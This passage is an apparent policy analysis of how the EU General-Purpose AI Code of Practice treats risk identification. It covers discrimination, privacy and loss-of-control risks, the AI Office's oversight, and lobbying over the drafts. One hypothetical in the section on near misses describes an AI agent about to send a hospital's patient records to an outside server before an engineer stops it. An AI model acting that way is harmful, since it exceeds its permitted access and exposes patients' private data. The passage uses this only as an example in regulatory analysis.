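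Civil society organisations followed with their joint letter. The signatories of *Civil society’s urgent warning* included the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. They were also worried about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the Chairs had placed in the same appendix. They listed six consequences:

- providers would choose risks from an optional list instead of investigating which risks their models posed;
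- the burden of assessment would shift to the companies that build products on the models;
- external evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider had identified;
- providers could refuse to give product developers information about optional risks they had not selected;
- the Code would be a poor basis for later technical standards, because fundamental rights appeared in it only for information;
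- the Code would depart from the international scientific report on AI safety, which describes biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms.

The most practical consequence is for product developers. Suppose a small software company wants to build a tool for screening tenants and asks the model provider about racial bias. If the provider never selected discrimination as a risk to assess, it may refuse to answer. Even a cooperative provider might have little to tell the company, because it might never have run the tests.

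The organisations also disputed the Chairs' claim that risks to fundamental rights arise mainly in finished products. They argued that these risks are linked to how developers train and fine-tune the models, and that the Act expects providers to deal with systemic risks even where other companies have duties of their own. This is partly persuasive, because a risk can arise at both levels and one company's duty does not make another's unnecessary.

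### Replies from the Commission, the Chairs and companies

A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that it would answer the legislators in due course and would not take a position until it had the final draft. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, welcomed the letter's comments on the law's scope and its suggestions for better wording. Benifei had met the AI Office on the day he and the others sent the letter, and came away expecting improvements. He said he thought the United States was putting pressure on the EU.

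The companies' position on discrimination is less well documented, but there is some indication of it in their safety frameworks, the internal policies on severe risks that the Chairs cited in their explainer. According to the joint letter, only one of these frameworks set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way, and Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. The compulsory list in the third draft was therefore close to what the companies already did. These omissions do not show that the companies considered bias unimportant, since they may deal with it in other policies. As the organisations argued, existing practice also does not show what the Act requires.

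Hugging Face did not want a list built around extreme dangers. In December 2024 it proposed a category for inappropriate deployment in critical settings, which would probably cover a biased model in a benefits office. On this point, the company was closer to the civil society organisations than to the Chairs.

### How far the final text met the objection

The final text met the objection in substance on one point, because signatories can no longer ignore fundamental rights when they look for risks. It drops the phrase "for potential consideration" and makes fundamental rights, like public safety, one of the types of risk from which every signatory compiles its list. Signatories must also describe the process to the AI Office. These changes answer much of the complaint that providers would select risks instead of investigating them.

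The final Code did not restore discrimination as a risk that every signatory must assess. It makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an "essential characteristic" of a systemic risk, so the condition that critics had attacked is, if anything, more prominent than in the third draft.

Suppose a signatory finds that its model gives lower scores to job applications written in a regional dialect. It lists discrimination as a possible risk and considers how widely companies use the model, but removes the risk after noting that older models show the same bias and concluding that it is not specific to advanced capabilities. If its reading of that condition is correct, it has complied with the Code. Another signatory with an identical model might find that the bias has grown compared with older models and identify discrimination as a systemic risk. It would then have to test the model for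 the risk, decide what level is acceptable and delay release if the model exceeds that level. The condition therefore still allows providers to avoid addressing the risk, as CDT had warned about the third draft.

The AI Office can question the first signatory's conclusion, which it could hardly have done under the first two drafts. The Model Report has to describe the identification process, but the Code does not expressly require signatories to give a reason for each risk they discard, so a vague description might leave the AI Office unaware that the signatory had found any bias. The Chairs asked the Commission to apply the rules only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, so they probably did not expect most signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk.

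Several of the consequences in the joint letter therefore remain possible. The final text generally requires external evaluators to examine identified systemic risks, so they need not test for discrimination if the signatory has discarded that risk. The safety chapter requires signatories to give the Model Report to the AI Office, but not to the company building the tenant-screening tool. A recital recognises the importance of cooperating with such companies, but creates no specific duty to tell them about bias.

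The legislators had more success on democracy, because the compulsory entry on manipulation now mentions democratic processes, unlike in the third draft. A signatory must assess that risk whatever its view on specificity. This is still less than the legislators asked for, because a model can spread false political claims without anyone using it to manipulate voters.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They must consider these incidents when they next compile their list of risks, so a discrimination scandal could lead a signatory to reconsider discrimination after discarding it as a risk. This safeguard is especially weak for discrimination because someone whose application a model unfairly rejects usually sees only the rejection. The pattern becomes visible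 only when somebody compares many decisions.

The legislators' reactions were mixed. On 9 July, the day before the Code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about late changes. The group criticised "the weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions" and the removal of measures on public transparency. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the critics included Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, all of whom had signed the letter in March. Benifei nevertheless urged companies to follow the Code, saying that they had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold it.

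## The process for selecting further risks

Under the third draft and the final text, a signatory has to assess discrimination or privacy risks only if its own selection process identifies them. The first draft had no such process. The process began as a few lines of encouragement, and the Chairs rewrote it in each later text. By July 2025 it had become a series of steps that every signatory must follow and describe to the AI Office.

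### Encouragement in the second draft

Commitment 7 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is three short paragraphs long and, unlike most of the commitments around it, has no detailed measures. On selection, it requires Signatories only to include the compulsory risks and to use the Chairs' criteria as a basis for including others. It encourages them to apply their own criteria, draw on the list of additional risks, and bring in outside experts and stakeholders from civil society, academia and government, "with a best-effort to engage a diverse range of voices".

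The Chairs said they wanted to stay close to existing risk management standards without "prescribing an overly fixed process", and that providers would have "full flexibility" to adapt as best practices changed. There was a case for this, because few people had experience of searching a general-purpose model for risks to a whole society. But nobody could have said when a signatory had searched enough. A company that read through the criteria in an afternoon and found nothing to add would have complied with Commitment 7, as would one that spent a month interviewing doctors, trade unions and data protection experts.

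The draft was stricter about how often signatories had to identify risks. They had to repeat the process before the final training run, at milestones during training, before deployment, and at least every six months after deployment.

### A conditional duty in the third draft

Respondents to the second draft asked the Chairs to clarify the scope and process of risk identification. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs wrote that they had "cautiously balanced" guidance for signatories against keeping the process "practical and feasible". The European Commission (2025) described that draft as a concise list of high-level commitments with more detailed measures to implement them. The commitments and the measures differ noticeably on risk identification.

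Commitment II.3 gives no threshold for which risks are "significant enough" to select, so on its own it would let each company decide. But Measure II.3.1 requires companies to select any further risk that is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The measure applies "where it can be reasonably foreseen" that a model will pose a risk, so a signatory that never looked for the risk could not plead ignorance if the evidence was easy to find. The measure lists evidence to consider, such as risks seen in similar models on the market, current research, and the knowledge and views of experts and of groups the model is likely to affect. If several rival models had already leaked users' medical details, a signatory could hardly claim that a similar leak from its own model was unforeseeable.

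Signatories had to consider this evidence only "as appropriate", which weakened the duty in practice because a company could decide that it did not need to interview affected groups. Signatories also did not have to record every risk they considered. The Chairs noted that the Model Report would document the selection, but it might omit a risk that staff raised and dismissed in a meeting.

The third draft went further than the final text in one respect. Measure II.4.9 required signatories to look beyond risks from known capabilities where an effective assessment called for it. They had to carry out exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to find a model's flaws, and to include outside experts or lay people. The final text keeps open-ended testing but ties it to risks that the signatory has already identified.

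### The final text step by step

In the version published by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 2.1 of the final text requires signatories to:

1. list the risks that the model might pose and that might be systemic, using the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1;
2. analyse the relevant characteristics of those risks, such as their nature and sources;
3. identify, on the basis of that analysis, which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model;
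4. add the four specified systemic risks, whatever the analysis shows.

The signatory then writes scenarios for how each identified risk might come about.

The list in step 1 should be longer than the selection under the third draft, because it includes any risk that "could" stem from the model and be systemic, whereas the third draft applied to risks that a model "will" pose. A provider that considers a mass privacy breach possible but unlikely should therefore list it and address the uncertainty in the next step.

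Signatories must consider three kinds of information when they compile the list. The broadest is model-independent information, which is data and research not tied to a particular model. The chapter suggests eight ways to gather it, including web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or members of the public. Providers need not use all eight, because the chapter lists them as examples joined by "and/or". A provider concerned about privacy might look for cases of people using chatbots to identify strangers, read the research on how often this works and talk to a data protection authority.

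This process is slightly circular. The measure on model-independent information is part of risk analysis, where signatories gather information relevant to a risk they have already identified, but under Measure 2.1 they use the same information to identify risks. The sensible reading is that signatories search broadly at first, then gather more detail once they have identified a risk.

Signatories must also use relevant information about the model and similar models, including what they learn from monitoring models after release and from serious incidents and near misses. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, an engineer might stop an AI agent moments before it sends a hospital's patient records to an outside server. The company would have to consider this event when it next compiles its list, even though nobody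 was harmed. A new model has no record, so at first most of this information will come from earlier and competing models.

The remaining information comes from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts, and initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This addition lets the AI Office raise a new risk with every signatory without amending the Code. If it warned all of them that teenagers were becoming dangerously dependent on companion chatbots, each would have to take the warning into account in its next list, though it could still conclude that the risk was not systemic for its model.

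However, the AI Office can only pass on what it has noticed. In their statement on the final text, the Chairs worried that the Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments in the most advanced AI. They wrote that its staff had so many urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job" to do so. They asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. The Scientific Panel and the endorsed initiatives partly make up for this lack of capacity because they have their own experts.

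The final text also changed how often signatories repeat the process. The Chairs had dropped the fixed six-month cycle from the third draft to avoid unnecessary work. Under the final text, a signatory must update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, and must base each update on a full risk assessment, starting with identification. Exceptions apply, for instance if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed. Signatories can also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so they may be able to reject a risk again for the same reasons.

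### What signatories decide and what the AI Office can check

Signatories have most of their discretion in step 3, because Measure 2.1 contains no rule for selecting risks based on the analysis. The essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2 narrow the choice, but signatories apply these themselves, including the disputed condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

A signatory can also reject a risk without testing the model for it. The glossary allows model evaluations at every stage of risk assessment, but the chapter requires them only for identified risks. A company could therefore conclude from published studies that its model is no more biased than older ones, without running the comparison itself. Whether that is good enough depends on how similar the models in the studies are to its own. Under a recital, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the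 objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which supports a demanding standard.

Consulting outsiders was also optional in the second and third drafts, and remains so in the final text. The second draft encouraged it. Under the third, companies were to consider the views of experts and affected groups where appropriate. The final text lists interviews and community consultations among the possible methods, and a recital recognises the importance of engaging civil society and academia.

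The AI Office can examine these decisions through the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must describe in the report how it identified risks, explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products, and describe the resulting systemic risks with a justification. The Code does not expressly require a reason for every rejected risk, but Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the model has been used and how the signatory expects people to use it. If that description mentions recruitment at thousands of companies and the identified risks do not include discrimination, the AI Office has good reason to ask why.

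The AI Office can also ask for internal records. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show the Office on request that they followed the Code. A decision to reject a well-known risk would presumably count as a key decision. It is less clear how long a signatory must keep this record, because the ten-year retention rule comes before this requirement and refers to other documents, such as descriptions of the model's architecture.

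The AI Office may see the identification process only after the model is on the market. Signatories normally provide the Model Report by the time of release, but if the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, it may submit the full report up to 15 business days late and provide an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must contain the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not describe how the signatory identified its risks.

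### Why identifying more risks costs more

A company that identifies an additional risk takes on additional work, and under the second draft the amount was considerable. Suppose it had added privacy to the compulsory risks. It would have had to:

- define risk tiers for privacy, including a level it considered unacceptable, and justify them;
- describe the safeguards intended for each tier;
- estimate when it expected to build a model that would reach each remaining tier;
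- analyse the risk, gather evidence on it and report how far the safeguards reduced it.

A company that had left privacy out would have avoided all of this.

The second draft's key performance indicators, which were sample targets for measuring compliance, made the problem worse. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a signatory had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. A company that identified only the five compulsory risks and defined tiers for all of them would score 100 per cent, while a more careful company that identified eight and had defined tiers for seven would score 87.5 per cent. No indicator measured how thoroughly signatories searched for risks. The Chairs had called the indicators preliminary, and they removed all of them from the third draft because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that companies could meet the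 targets without serving their purpose.

The Chairs knew that paperwork can discourage people from looking for risks. The first draft required the report to the AI Office to match what a company used internally for its decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and would harm internal decision-making. The Chairs gave a possible example, that legal departments might require strict approval before staff research systemic risks. In the second draft, they removed the requirement but attached risk tiers to every identified risk.

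The third draft reduced the burden of selecting a further risk after more feedback. Tiers became compulsory only for the risks on the compulsory list and optional for others "where they may not be appropriate". Signatories also had to forecast only dangerous capabilities, because respondents had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. These changes met requests for flexibility but did not address Hugging Face's concern about the burden of the compulsory risks on smaller developers. CDT and other civil society critics feared that companies would ignore the optional risks altogether.

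The final text is slightly stricter than the third draft about the use of tiers. Measure 4.1 makes tiers the normal method for every identified risk and allows other criteria only for unspecified risks that tiers do not suit. Tiers must also refer to model capabilities, which suits some risks better than others. For privacy, a company could base a tier on how often its model correctly identifies the person behind an anonymous account. Bias in hiring is a tendency of the model rather than a capability, so it would probably need a separate criterion.

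Whichever method the signatory uses, the heavier obligations still apply. It has to run evaluations that are at least state of the art, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, monitor the model after release and, in most cases, give external evaluators access. For every relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs in the Model Report. An additional risk can also make it harder to avoid the six-monthly update, because one way to do so is to show, for each identified risk, that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Above all, if the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it may have to delay the release.

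The process in Measure 2.1 moves this incentive to a later step. A long list of candidates adds little work, since the signatory only has to analyse their characteristics. The demanding obligations begin when it identifies one of them as systemic. A company that wants to save work therefore has more reason to reject most candidates in step 3 than to keep its first list short.

Signatories still have reasons to identify a risk. Article 55 applies to all systemic risks that a model may pose, including those a signatory overlooked, and a company that has assessed a risk can better defend itself after an incident. The chapter also allows less scrutiny for small risks than for large ones. But these benefits are uncertain and may take years to arrive, whereas the evaluations and possible delay affect the next release. A simple improvement would be to require signatories to explain each rejected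 risk in one or two sentences, so that leaving a risk out would also take some work.

### One model under the four texts

Suppose a company is about to release one of the most capable models of its day, and its staff know four things about it:

- **Exploit writing:** the model can find flaws in widely used server software and write working attack code without human help.
- **Biased hiring:** thousands of employers plan to rank job applicants with the model, and in tests it gives lower scores to people with certain surnames. Older and weaker models have about the same bias.
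- **Privacy breaches:** the model can identify the people behind anonymous accounts, thousands at a time, by combining their posts with leaked data. Older models rarely managed this.
- **Automated AI research:** the company already uses the model to design and run most of the experiments for its successor, with staff approving each step.

The first draft's list of six risks includes cyber offence, large-scale illegal discrimination and automated AI research. The company could argue that one of these is not "particularly relevant" to its model, but the argument would be weak given these facts. It could leave out privacy without giving a reason.

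The second draft gives a similar result in a different way. The exploits could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the hiring tool closely matches one of the Chairs' own examples of discrimination. Automated research comes under loss of human oversight, because that entry includes capabilities that could greatly accelerate AI research. For privacy, the company has to use the Chairs' criteria, several of which favour including the risk. For example, one person could expose thousands of others, and nobody could make the accounts anonymous again. But the draft does not state that meeting these criteria makes inclusion compulsory, and the company knows that including the risk would require it to define tiers, plan safeguards and make forecasts.

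The third draft reverses the positions of the hiring and privacy risks. The company must select the privacy risk because it is foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities, as older models could seldom do the same. The hiring risk is just as foreseeable, but on a narrow reading it is not specific to advanced capabilities, so the company can leave it out. *Civil society's urgent warning* described the Code as downgrading risks to fundamental rights to "voluntary measures". In this example, that description fits discrimination but not privacy, where the company has a firmer duty than before.

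Under the final text, the company should put hiring and privacy on its initial list and analyse them. It would probably have to identify privacy as a systemic risk if the harm is large enough to affect the Union market and can spread through products built on the model. It can reject the hiring risk for the same reason as under the third draft, but it must now describe its identification process to the AI Office.

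Automated research is the most complicated case. The company must assess it under loss of control, but that entry does not clearly cover the pace of research while staff can still direct and stop the model. The company would then have to consider the pace through steps 1 to 3, perhaps as a risk to society as a whole. One reason to do so is that Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk.

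The company's researchers use the model long before its release, so the timing of the assessment also matters. The second draft required the company to assess systemic risks before deploying a model, even internally. The final text requires the full process at least before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company must assess risks continuously, but it can use lighter tests at points it chooses. The model may therefore have done much of the work on its successor before the company works through Measure 2.1 in full.

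| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated exploit writing | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Biased hiring at scale | Must assess, unless not "particularly relevant" | Must assess | May leave out on a narrow reading of "specific to" | Must consider; may reject on the same narrow reading |
| Mass privacy breaches | May leave out | Must apply the criteria; no clear duty to include | Must assess | Must consider; must assess if systemic, which is likely here |
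| Automated AI research | Must assess as a separate risk | Must assess under loss of human oversight | Must assess under loss of control | Must assess as a cause of loss of control; pace alone depends on steps 1 to 3 |

The results for hiring and privacy depend on how the new model compares with older ones. If it were clearly more biased than its predecessors, the company would have a much weaker case for excluding discrimination under the last two texts. If older models could already identify anonymous users just as well, the company might be able to exclude privacy instead.

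### Practice and enforcement since July 2025

It is unclear how many signatories have identified systemic risks beyond the specified four. The full Model Reports go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Signatories publish summaries only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. These summaries need only describe the results at a high level, so they might not mention the risks that a company considered and rejected.

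METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has published an example of how a company could write this process into its policies. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, always includes the four specified risks. It selects others according to whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how large their impact could be, and attributes such as their speed and how hard the damage is to repair. METR cautions that the example may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent its recommendations, so it is not evidence of what signatories do.

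The August 2025 version of the example usefully goes further than the Code by having the developer promise to describe in its model cards, which are documents about individual models, "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them". An outsider could then see that a company had considered discrimination and judge its reasons for rejecting it. The same version is less helpful on which risks to consider. It lists five examples, including critical infrastructure and concentration of power, but leaves out discrimination and privacy, which are both examples in Appendix 1.1. By November 2025, METR had removed the five examples and added the condition that a risk can spread across the value chain, which brings the selection closer to the Act's definition.

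METR released the example into the public domain, so companies may copy it. The August version refers to "four primary risk categories", and a company's framework that uses that phrase may have copied it. Similar wording in several frameworks would therefore not show that each company had searched for risks itself and reached the same conclusion.

The AI Office has had stronger powers to check signatories' reasons for rejecting risks since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement actions from that date can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. With access to a model, the AI Office could test it for bias and compare the results with the signatory's reasons for rejecting that risk. It is not publicly clear whether the office has questioned any signatory about a rejected risk.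 Without enough technical staff, it would struggle to make such comparisons for every major model. In their statement on the final text, the Chairs supported a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines help more with the timing of the process than with selecting risks. As METR quotes them, providers must assess systemic risks "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest phase of training. This strengthens the case for examining automated AI research while a model is still used only internally. METR's November example accordingly includes a test before the developer uses a model "to run significant internal operations".

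The Chairs wanted the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing guidance on how to comply. They also recommended a review every two years. If the Commission adopts that schedule, the first review would fall in the summer of 2027, about a year after the start of enforcement. By then the AI Office should have received several rounds of Model Reports and be able to see how often signatories identify risks beyond the four specified ones.

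## How far the submissions explain the changes

When a draft receives hundreds of responses, someone has probably asked for any given change. A request that resembles a later revision is therefore weak evidence that the request caused it. The cause matters most for discrimination, because critics blamed corporate lobbying for its removal from the compulsory list, while the Chairs gave legal reasons.

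### A test of influence

A submission is more likely to have caused a revision if:

- its author made the request before the Chairs changed the text;
- the new text matches the request in its wording, or in some detail that others were unlikely to propose;
- the Chairs acknowledged the request;
- nothing else, such as a legal constraint, explains the change equally well.

The order of events can be hard to establish. Hugging Face published its comments on the first draft on 12 December 2024, two weeks after the deadline and a week before the second draft came out. It may have sent them to the AI Office earlier, and the publication date does not show when or whether the Chairs read them. Matching wording can also mislead, because the Chairs and their critics often copied from the same law.

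Failed requests are also evidence of how much influence a company had. If a company asked for twenty changes and got two, reporting only those two would make it look more powerful than it was.

### What the Chairs disclosed

The best direct evidence is the notes that the Chairs attached to their revisions in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In one informative note in the second draft, the Chairs cited respondents' objections when they dropped the rule that a company's report to the AI Office had to match its internal one. This is close to proof that submissions influenced the change, although the Chairs did not name the respondents.

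The notes on the risk lists are less helpful. The third draft has four, one for each part of the taxonomy, and the Chairs mentioned feedback in only one of them, to explain why they had restored the name "loss of control". In the same note, they explained the removal of discrimination only by writing that some risks "were found to be better addressed" by other laws, without saying who had found this. It could have been the Chairs themselves or the AI Office, which gave them legal advice.

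In their opening statement to the third draft, the Chairs credited feedback with "substantial changes" but traced few of these to a particular request. Someone may therefore have asked for a change even if no request for it was acknowledged.

The final text has no such notes. In the accompanying statement, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the Chairs wrote that they had incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which provisions these had affected. *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website, hosts an explainer and two sets of frequently asked questions that the Chairs wrote in response to questions from many stakeholders.

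Researchers could answer much of this from the survey responses, but the AI Office promised to keep those on the first draft confidential. It is unclear whether the Office has released any summary fuller than the Chairs' brief notes. Outsiders therefore do not know how many respondents wanted discrimination removed from the compulsory list, or whether any large provider wanted to keep it there. The published responses are probably unrepresentative too, since campaign groups have more reason than companies to publish their requests.

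### Who could reach the Chairs

Participants could comment through the surveys and attend working-group meetings. The Chairs also held workshops with model providers and met members of the European Parliament and member-state representatives on the AI Board. The Chairs listed these channels in the second and third drafts. The dispute was over how much more the providers gained from their workshops than everyone else did from the working-group meetings.

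Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated this in spring 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The groups campaign against corporate influence in Brussels, so their conclusions should be treated with more caution than the documents they quote.

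The groups found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. According to the groups' sources, participants did not receive the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them.

The general meetings allowed much less discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance through the online tool Slido and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which took part, said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

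In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained of the opposite imbalance, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be true, because providers were a small minority of the participants but had more direct conversations with the people writing the text. Those conversations had some justification, because the Chairs needed technical information that only providers had, such as how they test their models before release. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain also told the groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

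The Commission had not replied to the groups by the time they published. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). That is hard to reconcile with the Chairs' own list of channels, which includes the provider workshops.

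Many more organisations could submit written comments, but it is unclear in what form the Chairs received them. The AI Office had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these contractors reviewed or summarised the written responses. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for instance, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be problematic from a democratic point of view.

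*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. Their investigation gives no example of a summary that misrepresented a response. But if the Chairs relied on summaries, a detailed legal argument from a small organisation might have reached them as a single line.

Companies invited to the provider workshops did not always get the changes they wanted. Hugging Face was on the invitation list, but the Chairs kept the three compulsory risks that it wanted to make optional.

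Less is known about the last months of drafting, when the Chairs worked on the final text in private. The Tech Policy Press commentary *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, from the end of June 2025, alleges that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access at that stage. If so, the companies could have commented on wording that other participants had not seen.

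### Political pressure in spring 2025

Some critics thought that the US government had influenced the risk lists. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Act's negotiators feared the EU would weaken its rules under lobbying from US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. The negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) is mainly about the risk lists and begins by referring to the "current geopolitical situation". The letter connects the lists with international politics, but it contains no evidence that American officials had asked for changes to them.

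The best-documented American intervention, a letter to the Commission from the US Mission to the EU, probably came too late to explain the removal of discrimination. The letter called the Code excessively burdensome and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. News of it emerged at the end of April, about seven weeks after the third draft. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Kroet connects it with the risk lists. The Chairs later strengthened the duty to consider fundamental rights, which would be surprising if the US objections had decided this part of the text.

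Earlier American statements fit the timing better. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined US technology companies. These statements may have made the Commission more cautious in general, but they were not about which risks a company should assess.

The companies themselves had more specific leverage, because the Code is voluntary and would have achieved little without their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed concern that the Chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

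The Chairs could have anticipated objections that no company had yet made, as their stated wish to build on companies' existing safety frameworks suggests. Comparing submissions with drafts will not reveal this kind of influence, because no company made a request.

### Five changes compared

The table applies the test to five changes in the rules on risk identification. The last column rates the evidence that a request caused the change, not the merit of the change.

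| Change | Who asked, and when | The Chairs' stated reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria (second draft) | CDT Europe, in comments on the first draft, after the Chairs had invited suggestions | To include the considerations they had used to create the taxonomy | Weak |
| Discrimination removed from the compulsory list (third draft) | Google and Microsoft, in papers on the second draft | To focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities; other laws address some risks better | Moderate |
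| Narrower entry on manipulation (second and third drafts) | CDT Europe, in comments on the first draft | None specific to this entry | Moderate for the second draft, weak for the third |
| Structured process (third draft and final text) | Unnamed stakeholders, after the second draft; civil society organisations, in March 2025 | Stakeholders had asked for clarification (third draft); none published for the final text | Strong for the third draft, moderate for the final text |
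| Broad types of risk as the starting point (final text) | Eight of the Act's negotiators and civil society organisations, in March 2025 | None published | Moderate |

**Discrimination.** In papers submitted to member states, Google and Microsoft argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The papers respond to the two lists in the second draft, so they must date from after 19 December 2024, and Corporate Europe Observatory presents them as coming before the third draft. The Chairs then made the change the companies wanted.

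The two companies made this request in identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated their positions, although they could have copied from a common source, such as a trade association. The match is between two lobby papers, not between a paper and the Code, so it does not show that the Chairs followed the companies. The investigation does not show that the Chairs saw the papers either. However, the Chairs met representatives of the member states, who could have passed the argument on, and both companies could have made it directly in the provider workshops.

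The Chairs' legal explanation is plausible, but it does not explain the timing. The Act's definition of systemic risk did not change between December and March. In December, the Chairs had already named "specific to high-impact capabilities" as one of the considerations behind the compulsory list, which included discrimination. They must either have applied this consideration loosely at first or have come to read it more strictly within three months.

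A company's argument, legal advice from the AI Office or their own reconsideration could have changed the Chairs' minds. They had warned in December that they had not yet been able to address everything, but they had already reworked the entry on discrimination for the December draft, so they had evidently thought about it.

The companies' request probably contributed to the removal. Two of the largest providers asked for exactly this change shortly before it happened, and CDT Europe had asked for the opposite. It is unclear whether the companies persuaded the Chairs with a good legal argument or the Chairs agreed in order to keep their support. Tech Policy Press saw the weaker treatment of human rights as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests", a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Corporate Europe Observatory concentrates on successful requests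 about discrimination and copyright, so its account does not show how often the Chairs refused the same companies' requests.

CDT Europe had objected that the drafters were "implicitly calculating" the probability and severity of each risk, and it wanted them to weigh both more explicitly and on the basis of evidence. The Chairs published their criteria in the second draft but did not adopt that method. They said they had already been using these considerations, so the responses probably had little effect on the content of the criteria, though they may have persuaded the Chairs to publish them.

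CDT Europe had also objected to broad terms such as "disinformation" before the Chairs removed that word from the manipulation entry in the second draft. The change matches the objection, but the Chairs did not explain why they made it, and other respondents may have made the same point.

A more likely explanation for the further narrowing in the third draft is that the Chairs were aligning the entry with the Act's ban on manipulative systems. They widened it again in the final text, after the Act's negotiators warned about foreign interference and election manipulation.

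**The structured process** is the only one of the five changes for which the Chairs acknowledged a request, from stakeholders who wanted the process clarified. That request might have come from a company that wanted to know the minimum required of it or from a campaign group that wanted a stricter duty. The acknowledgement therefore shows that feedback prompted a clearer process, but not whose version the Chairs adopted.

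In a joint letter, civil society organisations said the third draft lacked "risk investigation and discovery". The step-by-step process in the final text comes closer to this, although the Chairs did not credit the letter.

The negotiators' letter quotes the same five types of risk as the final text, but both take them from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, so the match is little evidence that the letter influenced the text. The third draft's optional list already used these types, under three headings. The final text made them the required starting point for every signatory.

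Many critics objected that the third draft had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. They included CDT, the signatories of the joint letter, and CAIDP, a policy organisation that sat in three of the four working groups. The signatories asked the Commission to include these risks "in the list of types of systemic risk". Fundamental rights now appear in a list of types, but not in the compulsory list that the organisations had in mind.

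The negotiators were in a stronger position than civil society to obtain this change. They had asked Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, any Code that did not reflect the Act's core principles, and the Code needed the Commission's approval. Marietje Schaake, one of the Chairs, had publicly welcomed their suggestions. Van der Geest's account also suggests that the change came from the negotiators, since the organisers had told civil society to expect minor changes, and a new starting point for every signatory is more than a minor change.

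However, the Chairs also restored the Act's condition that a risk can spread across the value chain in the same appendix, although neither letter had requested this. They may have been bringing the whole appendix closer to Article 3(65), perhaps on legal advice, in which case they would have adopted the five types even without the letters.
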